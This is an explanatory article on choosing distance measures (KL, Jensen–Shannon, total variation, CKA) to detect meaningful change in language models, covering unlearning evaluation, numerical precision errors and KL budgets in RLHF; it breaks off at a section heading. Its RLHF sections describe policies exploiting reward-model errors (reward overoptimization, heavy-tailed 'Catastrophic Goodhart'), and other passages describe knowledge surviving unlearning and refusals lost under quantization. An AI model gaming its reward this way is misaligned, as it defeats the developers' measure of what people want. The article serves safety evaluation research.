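# Choosing distance measures that track meaningful change in a model's internals

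## What is compared, and what makes a change meaningful

In the study of neural networks, a distance measure is any number that expresses how far apart two models are, or two states of one model. Researchers use these measures to find out how much fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) has changed a language model, whether a procedure for removing dangerous knowledge has worked, or whether two separately trained networks solve a task in the same way. They often publish a single figure, such as a divergence of 0.02, a cosine of 0.74, or a similarity of 0.95. To judge from that figure whether the model changed in a way that matters, a reader also needs to know what the researchers compared, which differences the measure ignores, and what "matters" means in that case.

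### Activations, representations, attributions and policies

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In a typical model with seven billion parameters, each activation contains 4,096 numbers. If we run 500 prompts such as "The capital of France is", keep the last token's activation at one layer, and stack the results with one row per prompt, we get a 500 × 4,096 matrix. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) calls such a matrix a representation.

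An attribution is a list of scores for how much each input feature or internal component contributed to an output. For the answer "Paris", it might give 0.7 to "France", 0.2 to "capital" and almost nothing to "The". A policy is the model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to its possible next tokens, responses or actions. After the same prompt, it might assign 0.92 to "Paris" and 0.01 to "Lyon".

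The model computes those probabilities from logits, which are scores for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

### Three comparison situations

Subtracting one activation vector from another makes sense only if each position plays the same role in both. This holds when one model processes two inputs, because the same weights produced both vectors. Every kind of measure can then be used: straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the angle between vectors, the overlap between two lists of top-ranked components, and any comparison of the output probabilities.

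A model and its fine-tuned copy have nearly the same coordinates. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, matched each coordinate of a model to the best-correlated coordinate of a related model, using activations across many tokens. Between the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics-trained descendant, 96.2% of coordinates matched the coordinate with the same index. For the chat-tuned descendant, the figure was 100%. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's is therefore reasonable, and it can be informative. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) took the difference between fine-tuned and base activations at the same layer and token position, averaged over 10,000 samples of unrelated text. Adding that average to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning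 data. Each model had been trained on one narrow theme, and mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed the trace, so broader fine-tuning may leave a less obvious one. Outputs can also be compared. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) recovers signs of what a model learned in fine-tuning from the differences between its logits and the base model's, without access to the internals.

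Independently trained models do not share a coordinate system. Sweeney tested this on Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which come from separate pretraining runs. Using each coordinate to predict the same-numbered coordinate in the other model gave an R² of −0.971 on held-out text, worse than always guessing the average. A regression on all the coordinates together reached 0.467, so the two models have some information in common, but it is not matched coordinate by coordinate. Across three such pairs of models, only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates kept a stable match from one kind of text to another.

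Euclidean distance and cosine between raw activations are meaningless when two networks' dimensions don't correspond, so researchers use one of two other approaches. The first compares how each network arranges the same inputs. As Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) explain in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, researchers compute the distances among the inputs within each network, then compare the two tables of distances, so the dimensions don't need to correspond. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which gives a score from 0 to 1, is one such method. The second approach first fits a map from one representation to the other, using a rotation, a regression, or "stitching", in which a small trained connector feeds the early layers of one network into the later layers of another. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that stitching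 must succeed in both directions to show equivalence, since one network may have kept information that the other discarded.

Outputs can be compared directly if the models share a vocabulary, because the entry for "Paris" means the same thing in both. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) could therefore track the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average log-ratio of two probability distributions, between language models that differed only in their random starting point. The models' predictions converged early in training and then diverged sharply. They slowly converged again only in the larger models.

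### Metrics, divergences and similarity scores

Researchers use "distance" loosely for three kinds of number. A metric in the mathematical sense, such as Euclidean distance, is never negative, is zero only between identical objects, has the same value in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). A divergence only has to be non-negative and equal zero when the two distributions are the same. Swapping the arguments of KL divergence generally changes its value, so a paper has to state which model came first. A similarity score is higher for things that are more alike, usually with a maximum of 1.

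Subtracting a similarity score such as CKA or cosine similarity from 1 is not enough to make it a metric, because the result can violate the triangle inequality. Two models can then each be close to a third but far from each other, so groupings of models based on such scores are poorly justified.

### Invariance: deciding what not to count

A measure *m* is invariant to a transformation if applying it to the representations leaves the score where it was: *m*(R, R′) = *m*(φ(R), φ′(R′)) for every φ and φ′ of the kind in question. Klabunde and colleagues list six such kinds in common use:

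- reordering the neurons
- rotating or reflecting the whole space
- multiplying everything by one positive factor
- adding a constant vector
- applying any invertible linear map
- applying an invertible linear map together with a shift

Choosing a distance measure means deciding which differences to ignore. Neuron order is easy to ignore because the numbering is arbitrary. Ignoring invertible linear maps is more contentious. The next layer can undo any such map, which seems a good reason to ignore them. But when a layer has more neurons than the test set has inputs, a measure that ignores these maps treats all full-rank representations as equivalent, so it cannot distinguish a trained network from a random one.

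A distance measure can also register changes that make no difference to what the network computes. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, multiplied the hidden activations *h* of a small digit classifier by an invertible matrix *D* and the next layer's weights *W* by its inverse. Since (WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh, the network computes exactly what it did before, and its predictions agreed on every test image. Yet the cosine similarity between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average, and the overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after was 0.72. Attribution rankings can change even more. Sweeney relabelled the internal coordinates of four language models in a way that moved the logits by about 0.00002. None of the ten top-ranked coordinates kept its index, and mapping the labels back restored all ten. The retention figures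 above show that ordinary fine-tuning does not scramble coordinates like this, so the problem arises mainly when comparing separate training runs.

A measure for comparing outputs should account for the order of the columns. Otherwise, it would score a classifier certain of "cat" as identical to one certain of "dog".

The choice of inputs comes first, and no invariance can correct for a poor one. Khaous and Wisniewski compared speech models with the known acoustic layout of vowels in fifteen languages. The gap they wanted to measure, between trained models and simple spectral features, was 0.0545. Changing which vowel categories were compared, while keeping their number fixed, changed the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average. A distance depends on the inputs used to compute it, and papers do not always explain why those inputs were chosen.

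### Four senses of "meaningful"

In the most direct sense, a change is meaningful if the model's outputs differ on the inputs one cares about. For many purposes, this functional change is what matters, but it can only be measured on the inputs tested. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models may agree on a test set merely because it is easy, and then give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

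A change can also lie in how the model responds to interventions, meaning edits to its activations while it runs. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops mid-argument to try another approach. They extracted a direction associated with backtracking from a base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and another from a version of that model tuned for reasoning. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either one to the tuned model's activations made it backtrack more, but neither had that effect on the base model. Fine-tuning left the direction largely intact but changed how the network used it. The result covers only one reasoning model, but it shows that similar directions do not guarantee similar effects.

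Researchers can also compare the information that can be decoded from the activations, usually with a probe, a small model trained to read a fact off them. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested language models after unlearning, which is meant to remove chosen knowledge. When asked for the year of a certain stag party, models treated with three different methods gave wrong years, but a probe on an activation three layers before the last still produced the right one, 2005. The probes were trained on one part of the material and tested on questions from another, so they are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

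Softmax can cause this. If moving an activation along some direction raises every logit by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, so whatever the network stores along that direction doesn't show in its output. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that the information in the output can shrink to zero in this way while the information in the activation stays arbitrarily large.

Whether information is decodable depends on the decoder. Almudévar and Ortega define usable information relative to a permitted family of predictors, so two representations may differ for a linear probe but coincide for a more flexible one. Decodable information also need not influence behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a truthfulness probe down into component features and disabled them in groups. Disabling features chosen with the help of activation statistics flipped the model's behaviour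 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as disabling those that best matched the probe's direction.

Last, two models may behave differently after further training. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used one unlearning method to lower a six-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the targeted material from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. One pass of fine-tuning on that material brought it back to about 77%. This sense may be the most important of the four for anyone releasing model weights publicly, because recipients can train the model as they please.

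These senses can diverge even under near-ideal conditions. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on English and Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's next-token probabilities in both languages until the KL divergence between the two approached zero. By that measure, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when both models were then trained on Korean text for 500 steps, the bilingual model regained the language far faster than the oracle learned it. A third network, which started from random weights and copied the same oracle, learned Korean at roughly the oracle's pace. The bilingual model's faster learning therefore came from something kept in its weights that its outputs no longer showed, and not from the copying itself. The same thing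 happened with multiplication and division in place of Korean.

### Two errors

One error is to treat a trivial change as important because the measured distance is large. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) took a network trained to recognise handwritten digits and reshaped its hidden activations on 1,024 training images so that they formed a picture of two elephants when plotted together. A distance measure applied to the hidden layer would show a large change, even though the network's predicted label stayed the same for every image in the training set.

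Even so, a change that is trivial in one of the four senses may matter in another. In related tests, Braun and colleagues rewrote the hidden layer in ways that preserved the network's function exactly. When they added noise to the weights, several of the rewritten networks lost accuracy faster than the original. A change that doesn't affect a model's current outputs may therefore still affect how well the model withstands later modification.

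The opposite error is to assume from a small distance that nothing important has changed. The near-zero divergence between Lee's bilingual model and its oracle could lead to this error, as could a result in *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026), a study of unlearning in models that take both text and images. In one of them, LLaVA, unlearning on text alone cut the success rate of harmful visual prompts from 86% to 1%, yet the CKA between its visual representations before and after unlearning was 0.95. Anyone who saw only that score would have concluded that the model handled images much as before. In the other five combinations of model and experiment, a lower CKA did go with a stronger effect on behaviour, which makes the exception easy to miss.

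## KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence between output distributions

The usual measures for comparing the outputs of two models with the same vocabulary are KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence and total variation distance. Each reduces the difference between two sets of next-token probabilities at one position in a text to a single number. Researchers then average that number over many positions. Both the reduction to one number and the averaging can hide an important change.

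### Definitions, units and bounds

Let P and Q be two next-token distributions, which give token *i* the probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ. The KL divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

Like every divergence, it is never negative. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

KL has no upper limit, and it is infinite if Q gives zero probability to any token that P can produce. In theory, softmax never outputs an exact zero, but computers round very small probabilities down to zero. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) got infinite KL values from the small model Pythia-160M for this reason while tracing which components language models use for simple tasks (*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*). They reported differences in logits and probabilities instead, though the KL experiments they did run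 led to the same conclusions.

JS divergence avoids infinities by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

Each probability in M, the average of P and Q, is at least half the matching one in P or Q, so no ratio in the formula exceeds 2. JS therefore never exceeds ln 2 nats (about 0.693), or 1 bit. Swapping P and Q does not change it. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team chose JS over KL for these reasons when comparing models before and after reinforcement learning in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). The team kept only the most probable tokens at each position, and KL can be undefined when two shortened lists contain different tokens.

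Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two models give to each token. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any one set of tokens. Some papers, including *Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Okamura, 2023), leave out the half, so their version runs from 0 to 2.

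Pinsker's inequality bounds TV by √(KL/2), with KL in nats. If the KL at some position is 0.02, no set of tokens has gained or lost more than ten percentage points of probability there. That is reassuring about common tokens, but a dangerous token that used to be very rare could still have become many times more likely.

Total variation is a metric in the mathematical sense, but JS is not, because it can violate the triangle inequality. The JS divergence from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) is 0.368 nats, but the two steps through (0.5, 0.5) are 0.102 each and total only 0.204. With square roots, the direct distance is 0.607 and the two steps total 0.638, so the inequality holds. The square root of JS is a metric for all distributions, and Okamura proved that no power of JS above one half is. The square root is therefore the right choice for clustering models by their outputs.

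### The order of the arguments

KL weights each log-ratio by the first distribution, so the order of the two distributions matters. When comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, KL(before‖after) is large if the model used to produce something often and now rarely does, while KL(after‖before) is large if it now often produces something that used to be rare.

The two orders can differ greatly for new behaviour. If a token's probability rises from almost nothing to *x*, this adds only about −ln(1 − *x*) to KL(before‖after), or roughly *x* when *x* is small, however rare the token was before. The amount it adds to KL(after‖before) grows without limit as the starting probability shrinks. KL(after‖before) is therefore better for finding new dangerous behaviour, and KL(before‖after) for finding lost abilities.

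The same asymmetry affects models trained to minimise KL. Amos (2026) explains in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* that a model too simple to match its target tends to spread its probability over all the target's outputs when the target is KL's first argument, but often settles on only some of them when the model is first. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning usually puts the model being trained first.

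### Two synonyms and a dangerous token

Suppose a model completes "The house was very" with "big" 90% of the time and "large" 10% of the time, and fine-tuning reverses the two percentages. Almost no user would care. Now suppose another model receives a request for help with a weapon, and fine-tuning raises the probability of a token that begins a compliant answer from one in a million to one in a hundred. The probabilities of the other tokens shrink in proportion. Over a million such requests, the model would go from complying about once to about ten thousand times.

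| Measure (KL and JS in nats) | Synonyms swapped | Dangerous token rises |
|---|---|---|
| KL(before‖after) | 1.76 | 0.010 |
| KL(after‖before) | 1.76 | 0.082 |
| JS | 0.37 | 0.0035 |
| Total variation | 0.80 | 0.010 |

The harmless change scores far higher on every measure, by a factor of 21 on KL(after‖before) and 175 on KL(before‖after). These measures depend only on how much probability moved and from where, not on what the tokens mean.

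One remedy is to add up the probabilities of tokens that mean the same thing before comparing the distributions, so that the synonym swap scores zero. Another is to look at the log-ratio of individual tokens, which is 9.2 for the dangerous token and 2.2 for the synonyms. But a token that rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸ also has a log-ratio of 9.2, and users would almost never see it, so the ratio is only useful alongside the probability.

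Something like the synonym problem occurs in practice. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) compared the first token that language models predicted before and after fine-tuning. The original models gave high probabilities to filler words such as "the" and "a", and fine-tuning shifted probability from these to more relevant words. This shift could have obscured the differences of interest, so the researchers renormalised the logits before computing KL.

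KL also doesn't distinguish improvement from damage. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh et al., 2026) compared 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B with the originals. Quantized versions store the weights in fewer bits to save memory. Across all versions, higher KL went with lower benchmark scores (rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral). Among the versions closest to the originals, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant.

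The researchers set the cutoff for "closest" at a KL below which the correlation was not significant, so part of this collapse is built into the method. Among the closest versions of Qwen, KL still correlated at 0.94 with the number of answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For Devstral, the correlation was 0.55. The score depends on how many of those changes were improvements, which KL tracked poorly.

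### What averaging hides

Published KL figures are usually averages over every token of every prompt. A test might have 1,000 prompts with 200 response tokens each. On ten of those prompts, the original model almost always began its reply with a refusal, while the fine-tuned model does so only 0.7% of the time. KL(before‖after) is about 5 nats at the first token of each of those ten replies, which is very large. If nothing else changed, the average over all 200,000 positions is 0.00025 nats.

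The maximum over positions would be 5 nats. A high quantile might miss the change, because only 0.005% of the positions changed and so even the 99.99th percentile is zero. Averaging over only the ten affected prompts raises the result to 0.025 nats, and averaging over only the first token of each gives 5 nats.

None of these is best for every purpose. A maximum tends to grow with the number of positions tested, and one odd token can determine it. A quantile is steadier, but it misses changes that affect a smaller share of positions than the tail it cuts off. Looking at the tail also doesn't make KL a measure of quality. Nikolić and colleagues tried the median, the 90th percentile and the 99th percentile in place of the mean, and none of them ranked the near-original models reliably either. A restricted prompt set works well if the researchers already know which prompts the change is likely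 to affect.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested models on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, while storing the models' record of earlier tokens with only 4 bits per number. Qwen-2.5-7B complied with 465 requests it had previously refused, and all 465 new responses differed from the old ones at the first token. Mistral-7B changed from refusal to compliance on 50 requests, but its new responses first differed from the old ones at the eighth token on average, and in some cases as late as the 31st. Comparing only first tokens on harmful prompts would therefore catch all of Qwen's failures but miss most of Mistral's.

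Large changes at a few positions are also common after reinforcement learning. The Qwen Pilot Team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, computing JS at every token of solutions to competition mathematics problems. JS was near zero at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. To test whether the remaining positions mattered, the team had the original model write solutions but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with ones sampled from a trained version. Accuracy rose towards the trained model's as more tokens were replaced. Putting a similarly small number of the original model's tokens into the trained model's solutions brought accuracy back down to the original level. A low average JS would therefore have been badly misleading about the difference in ability, even though it described most tokens accurately.

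This pattern isn't universal. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model, in which it learned to imitate given answers, changed far more positions.

Grouping KL values by token can show what kind of change lies behind an average. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) averaged KL separately for each distinct token that a 3-bit model produced. The highest averages were for words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which often open a new line of reasoning. The 3-bit model also produced more hesitation relative to mathematical content, which an overall average would not reveal.

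### Why small divergences are hard to compute

When two models' output distributions at a position are almost identical, with P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.5001, 0.4999), the two terms in KL(P‖Q) are about −0.00009999 and +0.00010001. They nearly cancel and leave 0.00000002, which is 5,000 times smaller than either term.

FP32, the standard 32-bit number format, can be off by up to 0.00000003 when it stores logarithms of this size. This rounding error can be as large as the true KL, so the computed KL may be zero, twice the true value, or negative.

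Rounding errors eventually swamp the KL divergence between two distributions as they get closer. If their probabilities differ by a small relative amount δ, the individual terms in the KL sum are proportional to δ, but the sum is proportional to δ². Amos points out that JS has the same problem because it is the average of two KL divergences.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, measured how often this goes wrong in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. They compared its results with exact references for millions of pairs of distributions. For families that describe a single number, such as the normal and exponential distributions, the outcome depended on the size of the true KL:

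- Between 0.1 and 1, only 0.1% of FP32 results were off by 1% or more.
- Near 10⁻⁷, 86% were.
- From 10⁻¹⁰ down, nearly all were, and about three in ten were negative.

In FP16, which uses 16 bits per number, the same errors appeared at divergences about 10,000 times larger, so results were already unreliable near 0.001. The usual advice to PyTorch users who get a negative KL is to replace it with zero. This removes the negative values but leaves the many wrong results that are positive.

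Rounding also changes the model outputs from which a divergence is computed. Yang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with the same weights in two ways, once over whole passages and once token by token. The true KL between the two runs was 8 × 10⁻¹¹ in FP32, 0.000018 in FP16, and 0.0011 in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer significant digits than FP16. In BF16, the most likely token differed at 1.9% of positions. With a different implementation of attention, the BF16 KL rose to 0.039 and the most likely token differed at 8% of positions.

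A mean KL of 0.001 between a model and its fine-tuned copy may therefore come from rounding when the models were run, rather than from anything the copy learned. The lost refusals in the example above, with a mean KL of 0.00025, would be well below this level in BF16.

### Layer rankings and circuit scores

These errors matter most when researchers rank small divergences. Yang and colleagues quantized the 28 layers of the same Qwen model to 8 bits, one layer at a time, and ranked the layers by the resulting KL. Engineers use such rankings to decide which layers to leave at higher precision. The true KL values ranged from 0.000036 to 0.00026. PyTorch's standard KL function, working in FP16, returned a negative average for 24 of the layers and put 19 of the 378 pairs of layers in the wrong order. With another averaging setting, it returned zero for every layer.

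The practical damage was modest. The task was to protect the eight most sensitive layers, and the most common FP16 setting still selected the right ones. The worst method, a different PyTorch function in BF16, picked four wrong layers and raised the true KL of the resulting model by 9.8%, but the model's ability to predict text hardly changed. At 4 bits, where the divergences were about a hundred times larger, most methods made few mistakes.

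Circuit discovery, the search for the internal connections that a model uses for a task, produces even smaller numbers. One method removes each connection, or edge, in turn and scores it by the KL between the outputs with and without it. Yang and colleagues checked the scores from the auto-circuit software library on three tasks: identifying who receives an object in a sentence, choosing a later year, and completing the documentation of Python code. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or more than 10% off.

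| Task and model | Wrong scores, FP32 | Top 1,000 edges recovered, FP32 | Wrong scores, FP16 | Top 1,000 edges recovered, FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, GPT-2 small | 19.3% | 100% | 81.4% | 96.3% |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | 45.8% | 100% | 6.8% | 69.8% |
| Recipient, GPT-2 medium | 58.8% | 100% | 81.1% | 37.5% |
| Documentation, 4-layer model | 2.4% | 100% | 54.2% | 95.9% |

In FP32, between 19% and 59% of the scores for the GPT-2 models were wrong, but the errors were confined to scores below about 10⁻⁶, and the 1,000 highest-scoring edges were the right ones every time. The errors can change which minor edges pass a very low threshold, but they should not affect a circuit built from the strongest edges.

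In FP16, however, fewer than four in ten of the top 1,000 edges on GPT-2 medium were correct. The share of wrong scores is also a poor measure of how many top edges are lost. On the later-year task, only 6.8% of scores were wrong, but about 300 of the top 1,000 edges were missing. The study used one batch of prompts per task and only a sample of GPT-2 medium's edges, so the exact percentages may not hold in other settings.

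### Computing KL from logits

A different formula avoids the cancellation. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so adding qᵢ − pᵢ to each term of KL leaves the total unchanged. If sᵢ = ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), the result is

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ (e^sᵢ − 1 − sᵢ).

No term can be negative, so the terms cannot cancel. When sᵢ is small, each term is close to pᵢsᵢ²/2, and a short series computes it accurately. In the example above, the two terms become about 0.00000001 each, and they add up to the right answer.

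This only works if the log-ratios are accurate, and subtracting two rounded log-probabilities would spoil them. It's better to start from the logits. If δᵢ is Q's logit for a token minus P's, then

sᵢ = δᵢ − ln Σⱼ pⱼe^δⱼ,

which keeps small differences that softmax would have rounded away. Yang and colleagues used a closely related method. It put all 28 layers in the right order in both FP16 and FP32, and it recovered at least 99.9% of the top 1,000 edges in every FP16 circuit test. Correcting PyTorch's KL function alone was not enough, because the FP16 probabilities it received had already lost the necessary detail.

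Converting the logits to FP32 before applying softmax gives much of the benefit without special code. In the layer experiment, every method ranked the layers correctly once the calculation was in FP32. For circuits, running the whole model in FP32 is better, because an exact KL between two noisy outputs is still noisy. Even when the scores were computed exactly, the edge rankings from FP16 GPT-2 models correlated at only 0.39 to 0.63 with those from FP32.

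The logit formula also has limits. Amos shows that an intermediate step in one version can overflow when the distributions are far apart, and that subtracting the logits can erase a very small difference. Software therefore needs to switch to the ordinary formula for larger divergences, where that formula works well.

The rounding error can change a model when a student is trained to match a teacher. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, found that standard code can change a student model even when its outputs already match its teacher's exactly. Yang and colleagues trained a language model to imitate an identical copy of itself, and it drifted to a KL of about 0.10 and disagreed with the copy on 13% of its top predictions. With the logit-based calculation, no weight changed. When the student started as a quantized copy of its teacher, the choice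 of formula made no measurable difference.

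## How far training has moved a model's policy

Developers use KL divergence to limit training as well as to describe its results. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. Developers then train the language model, or policy, to earn high scores from the reward model. The reward model makes mistakes, and a policy that trains against it for long enough will exploit them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the policy learns to maximise

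E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where r(y) is the reward model's score for a response y, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

### The penalty's direction and the chain rule

The policy in training comes first in this KL, so it penalises new behaviour heavily and lost behaviour lightly. A policy that drops responses making up half of the starting model's probability, and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, has a KL of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

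*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the optimal policy under this objective, π*(y), is proportional to π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β). With β = 1, three extra points of reward make a response about 20 times more likely relative to the others. The penalty discourages responses that were rare before training, but a high enough reward can make any response likely if its starting probability was above zero.

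The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum over tokens. This gives the chain rule for KL:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σₜ E[KL(π(·|y₍<t₎) ‖ π₀(·|y₍<t₎))],

where y₍<t₎ is the text before token *t* and the average runs over text that π itself writes. Per-token figures from a fixed set of texts do not add up to the same total.

An average KL of only 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 500-token response. A policy that keeps only a fraction *q* of the starting model's responses has a KL of −ln *q* from that model, so 10 nats is enough to restrict a model to one response in 22,000.

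### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also optimise against a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes *n* responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The usual formula for the resulting KL is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Each response has a rank *u* between 0 and 1, the share of the starting model's responses that score lower. The rank of one random response from the starting model is uniformly distributed, while the rank of the best of *n* has density nuⁿ⁻¹. Because the uniform density is 1, nuⁿ⁻¹ is also the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The KL divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) under the new density. Under that density, ln *u* averages −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

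For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats. For n = 1,000 it is 5.9, and for n = 60,000 it is 10. The derivation assumes that no two responses tie, so in general the formula is an upper bound. For example, if a prompt has only one possible answer, choosing the best of 16 changes nothing and the true KL is zero.

### Reward over-optimization and the square root of KL

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made KL the standard scale for studying how policies exploit reward models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements the study needed, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a GPT-3-type policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

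The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score went on climbing. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d = √KL, because KL grows with the square of a small change and its root therefore behaves more like a distance. Two formulas fitted the curves:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty strength. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

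Researchers came to describe KL as a budget, and √KL as a measure of how much a policy had been optimized. Gao and colleagues themselves warned against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL than best-of-n did before it reached the same gold score, and also before that score began to fall. In their runs, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they suspected that this depended on their settings.

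*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the square root in that formula. If the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy with a KL of K can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2K). For best-of-16 the limit is 1.92σ, and selecting by true reward gains about 1.77σ.

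The amount of preference data sets a second limit. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(K, ln M), so raising K much above ln M mostly exploits errors in the reward model. Aouad and colleagues tested this formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in reward. No single KL value is safe for every reward model, because the limit depends on the amount of data, although ten times as many comparisons justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

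### What a small KL permits

Pinsker's inequality, applied to whole responses, limits how much the share of unsafe responses can change. RLHF often moves policies by more than 2 nats of KL, and at 2 nats the limit is already 100 percentage points, so it no longer rules out any change.

For rare behaviour, the guarantee is weak at even lower KL values. Suppose the starting model does something dangerous once in a million responses. Best-of-16 can multiply the probability of any response by at most 16, so the rate stays below 16 in a million. Another policy with the same KL from the starting model, 1.84 nats, could do it in about one response in six.

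Any such limit also applies only to the prompts used to measure the KL. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that a small KL under the prompt format used in training does not limit the rate of unsafe responses in plain chat. Training can move the weights far in directions that barely affect the model's outputs on the training prompts.

These are worst cases, and a policy may never find them. Three papers from 2024 ask when optimization would lead it there.

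### Rare, extreme rewards

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the reward model's score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. Its result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential.

If scores are heavy-tailed under the starting model, a policy can have as high an average score and as small a nonzero KL as you like. Such a policy matches the starting model almost all the time, but with probability *c*/*t* it produces a response that scores above *t*. This adds at least about *c* to the average score. The table shows the KL for *c* = 10.

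| Chance that the starting model scores above *t* | KL at t = 1,000 | KL at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t² (heavy tail) | 0.08 nats | 0.00015 nats |
| e⁻ᵗ (light tail) | 9.9 nats | 10 nats |

When the distribution of scores has a heavy tail, a policy can reach the same average score with less KL divergence by shifting toward rarer, more extreme scores. This doesn't reduce the KL divergence when the tail is light. If the extreme scores come from errors, the true value of the responses may not improve at all.

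Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty lets the true value grow without limit. They concede that independence probably fails in practice.

Two open reward models showed little sign of heavy tails. On 16,000 responses written by Llama-7B-chat, the scores from Starling 7B-alpha looked roughly normal. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences found only text that Llama would almost never write. Producing the best of it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from Llama and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Catastrophic Goodhart has therefore been proven possible, but it does not seem possible with these two reward models, and a reward with a fixed maximum would prevent it. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment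 under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more, also prevents it for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

### Staying close to an imitator

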